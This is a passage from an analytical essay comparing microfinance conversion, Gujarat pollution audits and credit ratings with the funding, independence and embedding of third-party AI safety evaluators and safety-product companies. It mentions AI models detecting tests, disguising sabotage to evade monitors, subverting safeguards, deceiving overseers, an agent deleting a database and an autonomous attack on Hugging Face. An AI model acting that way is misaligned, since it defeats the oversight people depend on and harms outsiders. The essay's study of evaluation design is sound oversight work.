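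A more recent study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, covers 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. It compares for-profit lenders with nonprofits, including lenders that never converted from one to the other. The for-profit lenders had more borrowers and larger loans but were no more profitable relative to their assets. The difference in loan size was significant only at the 10% level.

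Some of these estimates are hard to believe. Taken literally, they imply that a for-profit lender has about four times as many borrowers as a nonprofit with the same assets, and also makes larger loans. A lender could hardly do both with the same assets. The study adds some support to the view that commercial lenders reach more people, but it provides little evidence about how conversion changes a charity.

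The most consistent finding across these studies is that converted lenders make larger loans. Their share of women borrowers probably also falls, by a few percentage points on the best estimate. How these changes affect poor borrowers is much less certain.

### What larger loans can mean

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 poor clients who owe $200 each. Some years after it becomes a bank, its average loan is $400. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

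| What changed | Original clients still borrowing | New, richer clients | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer clients replaced poorer ones | 500, owing $200 each | 500, owing $600 each | $400 |
| The same clients borrowed more | 1,000, owing $400 each | None | $400 |
| The lender added richer clients | 1,000, owing $200 each | 1,000, owing $600 each | $400 |

Only the first lender has moved away from the people it was founded to serve. The second may be a success, if its clients' businesses have grown and can use more credit. The third has widened its mission without abandoning anyone, but it might later give its poorer clients less attention because larger loans bring in more money for the same work.

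Loans also get larger at charities that never convert. In Frank's data, the average loan at lenders that stayed nonprofit rose from $303 to $557 between 2002 and 2006, or 84%. At those that converted, it rose from $867 to $975, or 12%. Frank also quotes a 2001 CGAP study's warning that a lender's average loan could easily double or triple as the program and its clients matured. Conversion may therefore have contributed less than it appears to the large increase that D'Espallier and colleagues found.

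At Compartamos, the average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006. CGAP thought much of this increase came from a change in the company's rules. Compartamos had kept first loans very small, and when it began offering a range of sizes, almost all new clients chose the largest. The old figures were low because the company had lent clients less than they wanted to borrow.

Researchers could distinguish these cases better with lenders' records than with averages. Following individual borrowers would show who stayed, who left and whose loans grew. The number of loans below a fixed size, adjusted for inflation, would show whether small borrowers were disappearing or just becoming a smaller share of a growing total. Records of rejected applications would help separate borrowers who moved to a cheaper competitor from those the lender turned away.

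Even complete loan records would not show how poor the borrowers were. To track that, a lender could ask each year's new clients the same questions about their housing, food and possessions, starting before it converts. CGAP suggested looking at where branches open, since location strongly predicts how poor clients are. It said it would hesitate to accuse Compartamos of substantial drift without evidence that its branches had shifted toward richer neighborhoods.

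Loan size and the share of clients who are women can also miss drift, because a lender can keep the same clients while putting their interests further behind its shareholders'. Three and a half years after the share sale, 98% of Compartamos's clients were women and its average loan in pesos had barely changed, according to the company. By those measures it had not drifted since the sale, but Yunus objected to how much it charged poor women.

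AI safety organizations have similar proxies. The number of reports an evaluator publishes, or the share of its work that involves frontier models, could stay the same while its tests became easier to pass. Either number could also fall for harmless reasons. The share would fall, for example, if the evaluator took on ordinary business customers while doing as much work on frontier models as before.

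### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

SKS, an Indian lender that also began as a charity, sold shares to the public in the summer of 2010. It had almost 6 million clients, mostly poor rural women. That fall, the state government of Andhra Pradesh restricted microfinance lenders after reports of suicides among heavily indebted borrowers, and many people stopped repaying their loans.

Critics blamed the profit motive. *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* describes the common account, in which commercial lenders expanded aggressively, saturated the market and lent people more than they could repay. The state government also objected to interest rates above 30%. An analyst at the Center for Global Development doubted that interest rates were the main problem, since people can get into debt trouble even at 0% and Compartamos had charged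 85% before tax.

Fast growth is a more plausible cause. Some Indian lenders were growing by 70% to 100% a year, while the number of microfinance borrowers worldwide was growing by 23%, according to CGAP's *The Next Decade of Microfinance*. Growth at that speed can hide bad lending. Suppose a tenth of a lender's loans fail a year after it makes them. If its lending has doubled from $100 million to $200 million in that year, the $10 million of failed loans is only 5% of the current total, so the failure rate looks half as high as it is until growth stops. Borrowers can also hide the problem for a while by taking a loan from one lender to repay another.

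Outside investment could have encouraged this growth, but the buyers of SKS's shares are unlikely to have caused the crisis, because SKS had been public for only a few months and lenders had made many of the troubled loans earlier. The prospect of a share sale is a more likely cause, since owners who plan to sell can expect a higher price if the business is growing quickly. A contributor to CGAP's *Recent Blogs* warned in 2010 that lenders rushing to list their shares could make poor decisions about growth, lending standards and governance.

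Commercial growth does not always end this way. Compartamos grew by 46% a year for six years, and in 2007 CGAP saw no more repayment trouble there than at other well-run lenders. One difference is that Compartamos had few direct competitors for most of that time, while the common account of Andhra Pradesh describes a saturated market. Competition may have held down the price of a loan, which borrowers could see, while weakening the checks on whether they could afford another one. That fits the earlier prediction that competition improves the qualities customers can judge and may worsen the rest.

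Lending records from the same villages would help settle the dispute over SKS by showing whether investor-backed lenders lent more to people already in debt than charities did. If both lent equally carelessly, a crowded market would be the more likely cause. If the investor-backed lenders were more careless, and grew more so as a share sale approached, the critics would have a much stronger case.

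## Does it matter who pays for a safety evaluation?

Unlike hospitals, insurers and microfinance lenders, which charge the people they serve, a safety evaluator may charge the company it is judging, and that company usually wants to pass. No one has measured how this affects the findings of third-party AI evaluators (outside organizations that test a developer's models), because they are too new and there are too few of them. Economists have measured the effect for other kinds of inspectors, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

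### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court that created the system expected some cheating, so auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

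These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

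The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
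- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low ones would have. False passes were 80% less common at the plants with assigned auditors. Those plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

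Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when a plant had not hired it. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Higher pay can't fully explain it either, because the new system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit, while a firm that had been skipping the measurements would have spent about 26,000 more to take them.

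The 29% figure may overstate how much auditors lied. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so an honest auditor might record a low reading that an unannounced re-check would contradict. Plants in both groups could do this, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons that testing a finished model is not enough.

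A bigger limitation is that Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, who chose the auditor, or whether anyone checked the work, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The experiment also took place in a state that punishes polluters. The regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which is probably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. Most AI evaluations aren't backed by an authority with comparable powers.

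### Credit ratings and product testing

Credit rating agencies are a simpler comparison, because they once changed who paid and little else. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to buy these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. The rise might have corrected earlier ratings that were too strict, but that would not easily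 explain why it was limited to these bonds.

Later research by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The team monitoring existing ratings of complex bundles of debt judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. This offers some support for separating researchers from salespeople, as Apollo first planned, but only if the researchers' opinion is the one made public.

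A tester can charge the companies whose products it tests and still keep a good reputation. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, to test electrical goods and many other products. Insurers, retailers and building inspectors rely on its safety mark, so manufacturers would gain little from the mark if those groups stopped trusting it. The tests follow written standards, so another laboratory can repeat them, and inspectors visit factories unannounced to check whether the goods still match the approved sample.

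Underwriters Laboratories was a nonprofit for more than a century. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. In April 2024 the company's nonprofit owner sold about $950 million of its shares on the New York Stock Exchange but kept control. As with Compartamos, the money went to the existing owner, not the business.

No published study seems to have compared the company's testing before and after either change, so the effect of shareholders on its standards is unknown. A useful measure would be the share of certified products that manufacturers later recall for faults the tests should have caught. This could work for a product like a heater, which may catch fire within a few years if it was badly tested. AI evaluators couldn't easily use the same measure, because a model's hidden tendency to deceive might never show up in a way that anyone could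 trace to a weak evaluation.

### What AI evaluators accept

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it was once open to them within limits.

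METR accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies (tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for use of their models). It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay to use that developer's models or do less research.

Transluce takes a more permissive approach and publishes how much it receives. In 2025, OpenAI employees provided 6% of its revenue and Anthropic employees provided 32%, all through unrestricted donations from their own holdings. The companies themselves gave no money. These figures exclude former employees, who may still own shares, so people with a stake in the two companies could have provided more than 38% of Transluce's revenue.

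Apollo usually charges the organizations it evaluates. It argues that, at least until a better arrangement exists, evaluators deserve fair pay, like their counterparts in established industries.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | No money from AI companies | Allowed if disclosed, none so far | Usually requested, at fair market value |
| Gifts | None from AI companies or frontier developers' employees | Allowed from both | No grants or investments from organizations it evaluates |
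| Staff with a conflict of interest | Reduced where possible, otherwise disclosed | Excluded if they have a significant financial interest | Excluded if they have a financial interest |

Apollo Research will not accept payment that depends on the result of its work. This policy rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but it would not have prevented the problem in Gujarat, where auditors also had to consider whether they would get the next contract.

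METR's rule makes hiring harder, because METR recruits people who could work for the companies it examines, and its ability to match those companies' pay depends on how much it can raise. An evaluator that refuses industry money may be more independent but also smaller, and a small team examining a large company will miss things.

### AEF-1 and embedded evaluators

Transluce's *Governance* describes the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. On December 4, 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard for when an evaluation can be called independent, with a checklist to complete for each evaluation. Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator's organization or finances. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts that bear on the evaluation. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio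 were early adopters.

These rules became more important in September 2026, when the leaders of several frontier companies committed to embedded evaluators, outside teams with access similar to that of employees. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the commitment covers training, evaluation and deployment. Previously, outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release, too late to examine how the developer had trained it or was already using it internally.

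More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter setting out what such arrangements should include. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, to be able to speak directly to the board, and to be able to publish their findings after a time-limited review. The company could request redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

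The letter sets three limits on financial ties between frontier companies and evaluators. A company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. A flat fee for the evaluation would be acceptable, but an evaluator that also sold the developer a lot of software would fail the second condition. If OpenAI became a major customer for Watcher, for instance, Apollo could hardly keep evaluating OpenAI under these terms. A safety organization may therefore have to choose which developers to sell tools to and which to evaluate.

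The first arrangements meet some of these conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic does not consider evaluators independent if they hold equity in the company they are evaluating. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

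OpenAI's program, which began in November, drew more complaints. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but that many safety researchers said the program fell far short of that. Apollo is sending six people to the program for four months.

### Are nonprofit evaluators independent of the industry?

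Even a strict ban on fees leaves indirect ties between evaluators and AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps these ties for the forum's twelve member organizations. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then fund evaluators. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to judge BP and Shell if its money came from a charity with similar ties to oil.

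Such a tie can exist even under strict rules like METR's ban on company money. One of METR's donors is Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and METR has worked with Google DeepMind on risk assessments. The gift doesn't break the ban, and nothing public suggests that it changed a finding, but a skeptical reader might want to know about it.

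Five days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected that the AEF-1 standard asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are negotiating for a job. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks because METR disclosed them in the assessment, which the question did not require. An evaluator that wanted to hide such talks could give the same answer.

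Scientific journals ask about a longer period. PNAS, for example, considers interests relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. A similar question in AEF-1 would have covered a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and then worked on a report evaluating OpenAI and other companies. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the researcher's recent job at OpenAI in the report's checklist.

Bak-Coleman also points to investment by competitors. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the group that evaluates it, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the groups examining OpenAI's models. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the investment does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the investment did create a bias,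 it would probably be toward harsher findings about OpenAI, which would harm accuracy as much as leniency would.

He writes that people involved in the forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard, which then became the subject of his second article. Evaluators and companies had answered similar criticism two months earlier. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of a serious OpenAI incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' former employees are well suited to judging models.

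Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its problems are likely to be, and few people have done so outside the companies. That is a good reason for evaluators to hire such people, but not a reason to leave their past employment out of a report. METR's refusal of company money is a real safeguard, but it doesn't address a complaint about donors, colleagues and careers.

Bak-Coleman gives no example of a finding that an evaluator softened. He says he is concerned with the structure and whether the public can trust it, not with anyone's intentions. His comparison with oil companies has a weakness, because many donors to AI safety groups give out of fear of what AI might do and so may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones. Some critics already complain about evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do as much good as possible with limited resources and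 has long funded work on AI risk. Funding could bias evaluations in either direction, and only comparisons like the re-checks in Gujarat would show whether it does.

### Fees, donations, access and jobs

A fee puts more direct pressure on an evaluator than any other industry tie, because the developer sees the report and then decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Suppose Apollo earned $500,000 for testing a model and hoped to test the next two for the same fee. If the developer disliked the report, Apollo could lose $1 million in future work, even if the contract for the first test guaranteed payment whatever the result.

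Donations usually come with fewer conditions than customers' payments. Transluce's donors at Anthropic gave without restrictions, and dozens of employees would be less likely to all stop giving at once than one purchasing manager would be to cancel a contract. But the donors may own Anthropic shares that would lose value after a damaging report, and they can stop giving without an explanation. A few large donors could exert as much pressure as a customer, and the percentages Transluce publishes don't show how many people gave.

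Access may matter more than money. If one foundation stops funding METR, another can replace it, but only Anthropic can let METR examine Anthropic's unreleased models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and too close socially to Anthropic's staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

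A developer could use its control over access without expelling anyone. It could give the next team less time or decide that a particular database was too sensitive to share. Evaluators who expected this might avoid the questions most likely to annoy the developer. Neither nonprofit status nor a large endowment protects them from this pressure.

The prospect of a job at the company being evaluated affects individual evaluators, and their employer may not know about it. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable even if METR as an organization has none. Excluding everyone who might want such a job would leave very few qualified people. A more practical rule would require staff to report job talks with a company when they begin, remove them from evaluations of that company, and make them wait before joining it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded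 assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

### Could AI evaluations copy the Gujarat reforms?

A shared fund would stop a developer from choosing whether to pay its own evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support the field. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring its founding members together to provide the first money.

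A shared fund would weaken the link between a particular report and a particular payment, but it would not make evaluators independent of the companies as a group. If five developers each gave $20 million voluntarily, one that disliked a report could still threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. All five might also prefer, for example, light scrutiny of models they use only internally. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their money, and a board without industry members would help counter their shared preferences. The Gujarat experiment is weaker evidence for such a fund than it may seem, because the researchers raised the money for the audits themselves and never tested a fund paid for by the polluters.

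Assigning evaluators may be more important than pooling the fees. If fees were pooled but evaluators weren't assigned, a developer could still pick the most lenient group and have the fund pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation, funding and independence.

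Random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where at least 34 audit firms took part each year and took much the same measurements. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members with different specialties, and perhaps two or three groups could investigate whether a model is sabotaging its own safety training. A clearinghouse could still choose among those few and rotate them, but it would need the power to make developers give its chosen evaluator access. That power would have to come from a law or a binding contract, but the companies' current commitments are voluntary.

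Fixed pay is the easiest reform to adopt, since evaluators such as Apollo already refuse payment that depends on the result. The amount also matters. In Gujarat, the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one properly, and buyers of AI evaluations should be suspicious of similarly low prices. If a careful investigation takes six people four months and a competitor charges only enough to employ two people for a month, the competitor has probably left something out. But someone has to decide what a thorough evaluation costs, which is harder for AI models because their tests are much less standardized than pollution measurements.

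Random re-checks would produce the evidence missing from the argument over nonprofit evaluators. A second team could repeat a sample of tests on the same version of the model, re-score a sample of transcripts, or confirm that the first team had the access it described. Re-checks also discourage cheating, but how well depends on the other reforms.

Suppose an evaluator can win another $300,000 contract by softening a report, and a second team re-checks one report in five. Softening the report is profitable unless being caught would lose the evaluator more than $1.5 million in future work, since the expected loss is one fifth of that amount. If a clearinghouse assigns the work, leniency wins no contract and might save only $50,000 in effort, so the risk of losing more than $250,000 in future work is enough to deter it. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument about their own design, saying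 that re-checks without assigned auditors give only weak incentives because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients.

Gujarat's auditors also submitted many readings, which made them easier to catch. With independent checks on 20% of readings, an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that softened three large reports in a year would have a 49% chance of having at least one re-checked. Re-checks of AI evaluations would therefore have to cover a larger share of the work to match the 89% chance.

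It would also be hard to find people to do the re-checks. The colleges that re-checked readings in Gujarat belonged to a different class of auditor and could not compete for the same plants. Most people able to re-check METR's work are its collaborators or rivals, or work for a developer. Government testers might be the best candidates, if the developer gave them the same access. Model behavior also varies from one run to the next, so a different result on one test would not prove that the first team had been careless or dishonest.

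Paying evaluators for accuracy, as the experiment did in its second year, would conflict with the letter's ban on any reward that depends on findings. The ban is sensible when the developer pays. An independent fund that paid a bonus when a second team's re-check agreed with the evaluator would have no reason to prefer favorable findings. But for AI, such a bonus could lead evaluators to report what they expect the second team to say, even when an unusual finding is right.

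The right to publish can expose pressure that none of the other reforms would prevent. An evaluator with that right can report, as Apollo did in December, that a developer withheld data or narrowed the assignment. Redactions are the main weakness. A company has legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone misuse a model, but it may also want to remove findings that embarrass it. A third party could rule on disputed redactions, and the evaluator could at least state how many there were and what kind of information they covered.

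A published AI evaluation will be more reliable if other researchers can repeat some of the tests and the evaluator knows they might. Publication alone doesn't ensure that a report is truthful. Auditors in Gujarat already had to send every report to the regulator, and 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance.

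## Do buyers of AI security and interpretability tools want what the mission needs?

A developer may want a lenient evaluation, but a company that buys security software usually wants it to work. If the same software also makes an AI catastrophe less likely, its maker can pursue profit and safety together. In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay published alongside Apollo's conversion, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that some tools serve both goals.

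Hobbhahn uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for systems that could do AI safety research themselves, including projects that would take an expert six months or longer. He is less sure that his argument holds for much more capable systems.

### The case for profitable safety products

Hobbhahn defines a safety product as one that makes money and makes AGI meaningfully safer. Improving it for customers should make it better against extreme risks too. He thinks evaluation software, monitoring, interpretability, automated red teaming and some computer security can qualify. His examples include Goodfire, the red-teaming company Gray Swan, the security company Irregular, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on standards and insurance for AI risks. He also praises two tools that nonprofits built, Inspect and Transluce's Docent, though he thinks companies could have built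 them too.

His main reason is that some of customers' current problems resemble the ones that worry safety researchers. Access controls that keep a dishonest employee out of a database would also restrict a misaligned model. A monitoring system that reliably catches one kind of failure can be adapted to detect another. Customers' current problems also occur often, so a company can test fixes quickly, using customer data that a research lab would struggle to get.

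Hobbhahn also expects safety to become a big market, perhaps comparable to IT security, which he puts at 5% to 10% of the IT market. Private companies would probably dominate it, and he wants some of them to be run by people who care about extreme risks. A firm interested only in profit would tend to wait for customers to ask for protection, which is too late for a catastrophe nobody has yet experienced. He also predicted that an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses venture investors supply such sums faster than philanthropists.

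In the essay, Hobbhahn thinks a lot of safety work doesn't suit a for-profit company. In his view, theoretical research and most governance work belong in nonprofits, because a company doing them would have nothing to sell and would have to switch to other work. Other research could support a small consultancy but not the growth that investors expect.

Hobbhahn says even a company with a good product can get "pulled sideways." Developers who buy its safety tests might then ask for tests of what their models can do, or for simulated tasks to train them on, and pay more for those. Or developers might be too small a market, and the company might start serving ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with extreme risk. Hobbhahn says he worries about motivated reasoning in his own decisions.

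One reader of the essay thought it too cautious and replied that successful startups often change direction, so founders should build whatever sells and return to the mission a year later with more money and a larger team. This would be deliberate mission drift, planned to be temporary. Investors and employees who joined for the first product would have to accept the second, and by then the company might depend on revenue from the first to pay salaries.

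### The case for trying a nonprofit first

Other people in the field advise founders to start with a nonprofit and consider a company only if that fails. Funders distort a charity's work too, but AI safety funders at least want to reduce the risks, so mostly the charity ends up following their judgment about how to do that. Customers generally pay for something that helps them right away. A company may raise far more money, but that does no good if it funds the wrong work, and in AI safety it is easy to believe you are helping when you aren't. The exception is founders whom the few charitable funders have already turned down, since a company may be their only option.

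Both sides accept that customers influence what a company builds. They disagree about how much of that work will still be useful when models are far more capable. If most of it will, customers who care only about this year's problems are unintentionally paying for protection against later ones.

### Will today's tools work on tomorrow's models?

Hobbhahn's case for building products assumes that enough of the work will carry over to the first AGI systems, which he calls a "very load-bearing assumption." He expects those systems to be scaled-up versions of current ones, with some breakthroughs in areas such as memory. He says that if too little carries over, building products is a distraction, and that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on new theory should reject his case.

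Suppose a nonprofit spends $5 million a year on work aimed directly at future systems, and could instead become a company spending $50 million a year on products for current customers. The company does more for the mission if over a tenth of its work also helps with future systems. It does three times as much as the nonprofit if the share is 30%, and less than a third as much if it is 3%. Nobody has measured the real share. This calculation may also overstate the company's benefit, because some product work could do harm, such as by helping developers build more capable models faster.

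The figure will differ even between parts of a single product. Software that records every command a coding agent runs should work on any agent that uses commands. Hobbhahn similarly argues that even if people can no longer read a model's reasoning, its interactions with other systems will probably stay readable for longer, because they take forms like code.

Methods for deciding which commands are suspicious are harder to carry over. Customers report blunders, such as when an agent on the coding service Replit deleted a database, and their reports help a monitor get better at catching blunders. But a capable model trying to evade the monitor would make its sabotage look like routine work. Customers can't report sabotage they don't notice, so their reports won't help the monitor catch it.

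Apollo itself argued in May that tests of current models don't show how the next ones will behave. This is consistent with its chief executive's claim that the software for building and running tests will carry over, since that claim doesn't cover the results. But Apollo's argument does imply that a company can't cite a long list of passed tests as progress against future risks.

A company could test how well its monitor carries over to newer agents by keeping one version unchanged for a year, then having the newest agents attempt hidden sabotage. If that version caught 80% of attempts by last year's agents and catches 40% by this year's, its detection rate has halved. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious safety product, but wrote in January that this "has not yet been verified in practice."

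### Who bears the loss if a tool fails

A tool that would work on future models still needs a buyer who cares whether it does, and whether a buyer cares depends largely on who bears the losses when the tool fails.

| Product | Usual buyer | Possible failure | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection testing | A business with an AI assistant | Hidden instructions in an email or web page make the assistant leak data | Mostly the buyer, partly its customers |
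| Monitoring of coding agents | A company that writes software | An agent deletes files or sabotages code | The buyer for most accidents, outsiders too if the code is widely used |
| Interpretability | A developer, or a company with a specialized model | The model relies on a misleading pattern or hides an aim | The buyer for a faulty product, the public for a catastrophe |
| Tests for deceptive behavior | A frontier developer | A model that misleads its overseers goes into use | Mostly outsiders |

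A hypothetical retailer faces a 2% chance each year of a prompt injection that would do $10 million of damage, 90% of which the retailer would bear. Testing that halves the chance is worth $100,000 a year in total and $90,000 to the retailer. The retailer therefore has reason to buy nearly all the testing that is worth its cost.

Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% chance of releasing a deceptive model that does $100 billion of damage, but could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. A test that halves the chance is worth $50 million to society as a whole but only $2.5 million to the developer. If the test costs $8 million, a developer that counts only its own losses would not buy it.

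Real developers also worry about their reputations, and many of their employees care about safety. But companies often act only after a visible failure. NPR reported that Altman promised employee-level access after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack harmed an outside company, and the publicity made it a problem for OpenAI too.

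The same thing seems to have happened with interpretability. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff scrambled to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Demand that follows a breach helps with dangers that start small, but not with a danger whose first visible sign is the catastrophe.

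The assignments OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November also differ in who benefits. Goodfire's assignment covers monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. A developer gains directly from finding out why an expensive training run is going wrong. Apollo is investigating whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards and whether models have tried to do so inside the company. OpenAI has reasons to want those answers too, but the answers matter more to everyone else and could embarrass OpenAI.

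Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list. Such limits might reflect weak demand for scrutiny, but a company with valuable secrets would set some limits even if it badly wanted an honest assessment.

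A seller could most easily combine the two kinds of demand in a product that monitors coding agents. Customers would pay for protection against accidents, and the maker could add protection against deliberate sabotage. But as in the earlier example of a team dividing its effort, customers would see little of the sabotage protection, so the maker would add it only if it was a priority for them or could be added at little cost.

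### Goodfire's plan to shape training

Interpretability could serve either kind of demand, and Goodfire has pursued both. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) described a product for understanding and editing AI models and compared the editing to brain surgery. The company said it aimed to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI and to "mitigate catastrophic risks" by making AI more transparent and controllable. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team, while its chief executive and chief technology officer came from a recruiting startup.

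B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million funding round in February 2026. Goodfire listed Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. It said the two main uses for its platform were making scientific discoveries and designing models.

The scientific work suits a commercial company well. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names Prima Mente, a healthcare startup, as one of Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente's model looks for Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA, and Goodfire found that it relied mainly on the fragments' length, which scientists had not previously connected with diagnosis. A customer like this wants a correct explanation, because a wrong one would send its researchers after the wrong biological signal. The customer can also test the explanation in later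 experiments.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the company's other customers include financial firms and governments. Deals start at seven figures. Many of these customers want a model that behaves in a particular way, and Goodfire hopes to provide that by using interpretability during training.

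McGrath explains the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, change the data and train it again. He wants to see what the model is learning from each example and choose which lessons it keeps.

In McGrath's example, a model trains on arithmetic problems written in pirate slang and learns both the arithmetic and the slang. Training makes many small adjustments to the numbers inside the model. Goodfire can split an adjustment into parts with labels such as "arithmetic" or "pirate speech," and another AI could then keep the first and reject the second. Deleting the pirate part fails because the data still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns to do it another way. McGrath says that methods that change what training pushes the model to learn work better.

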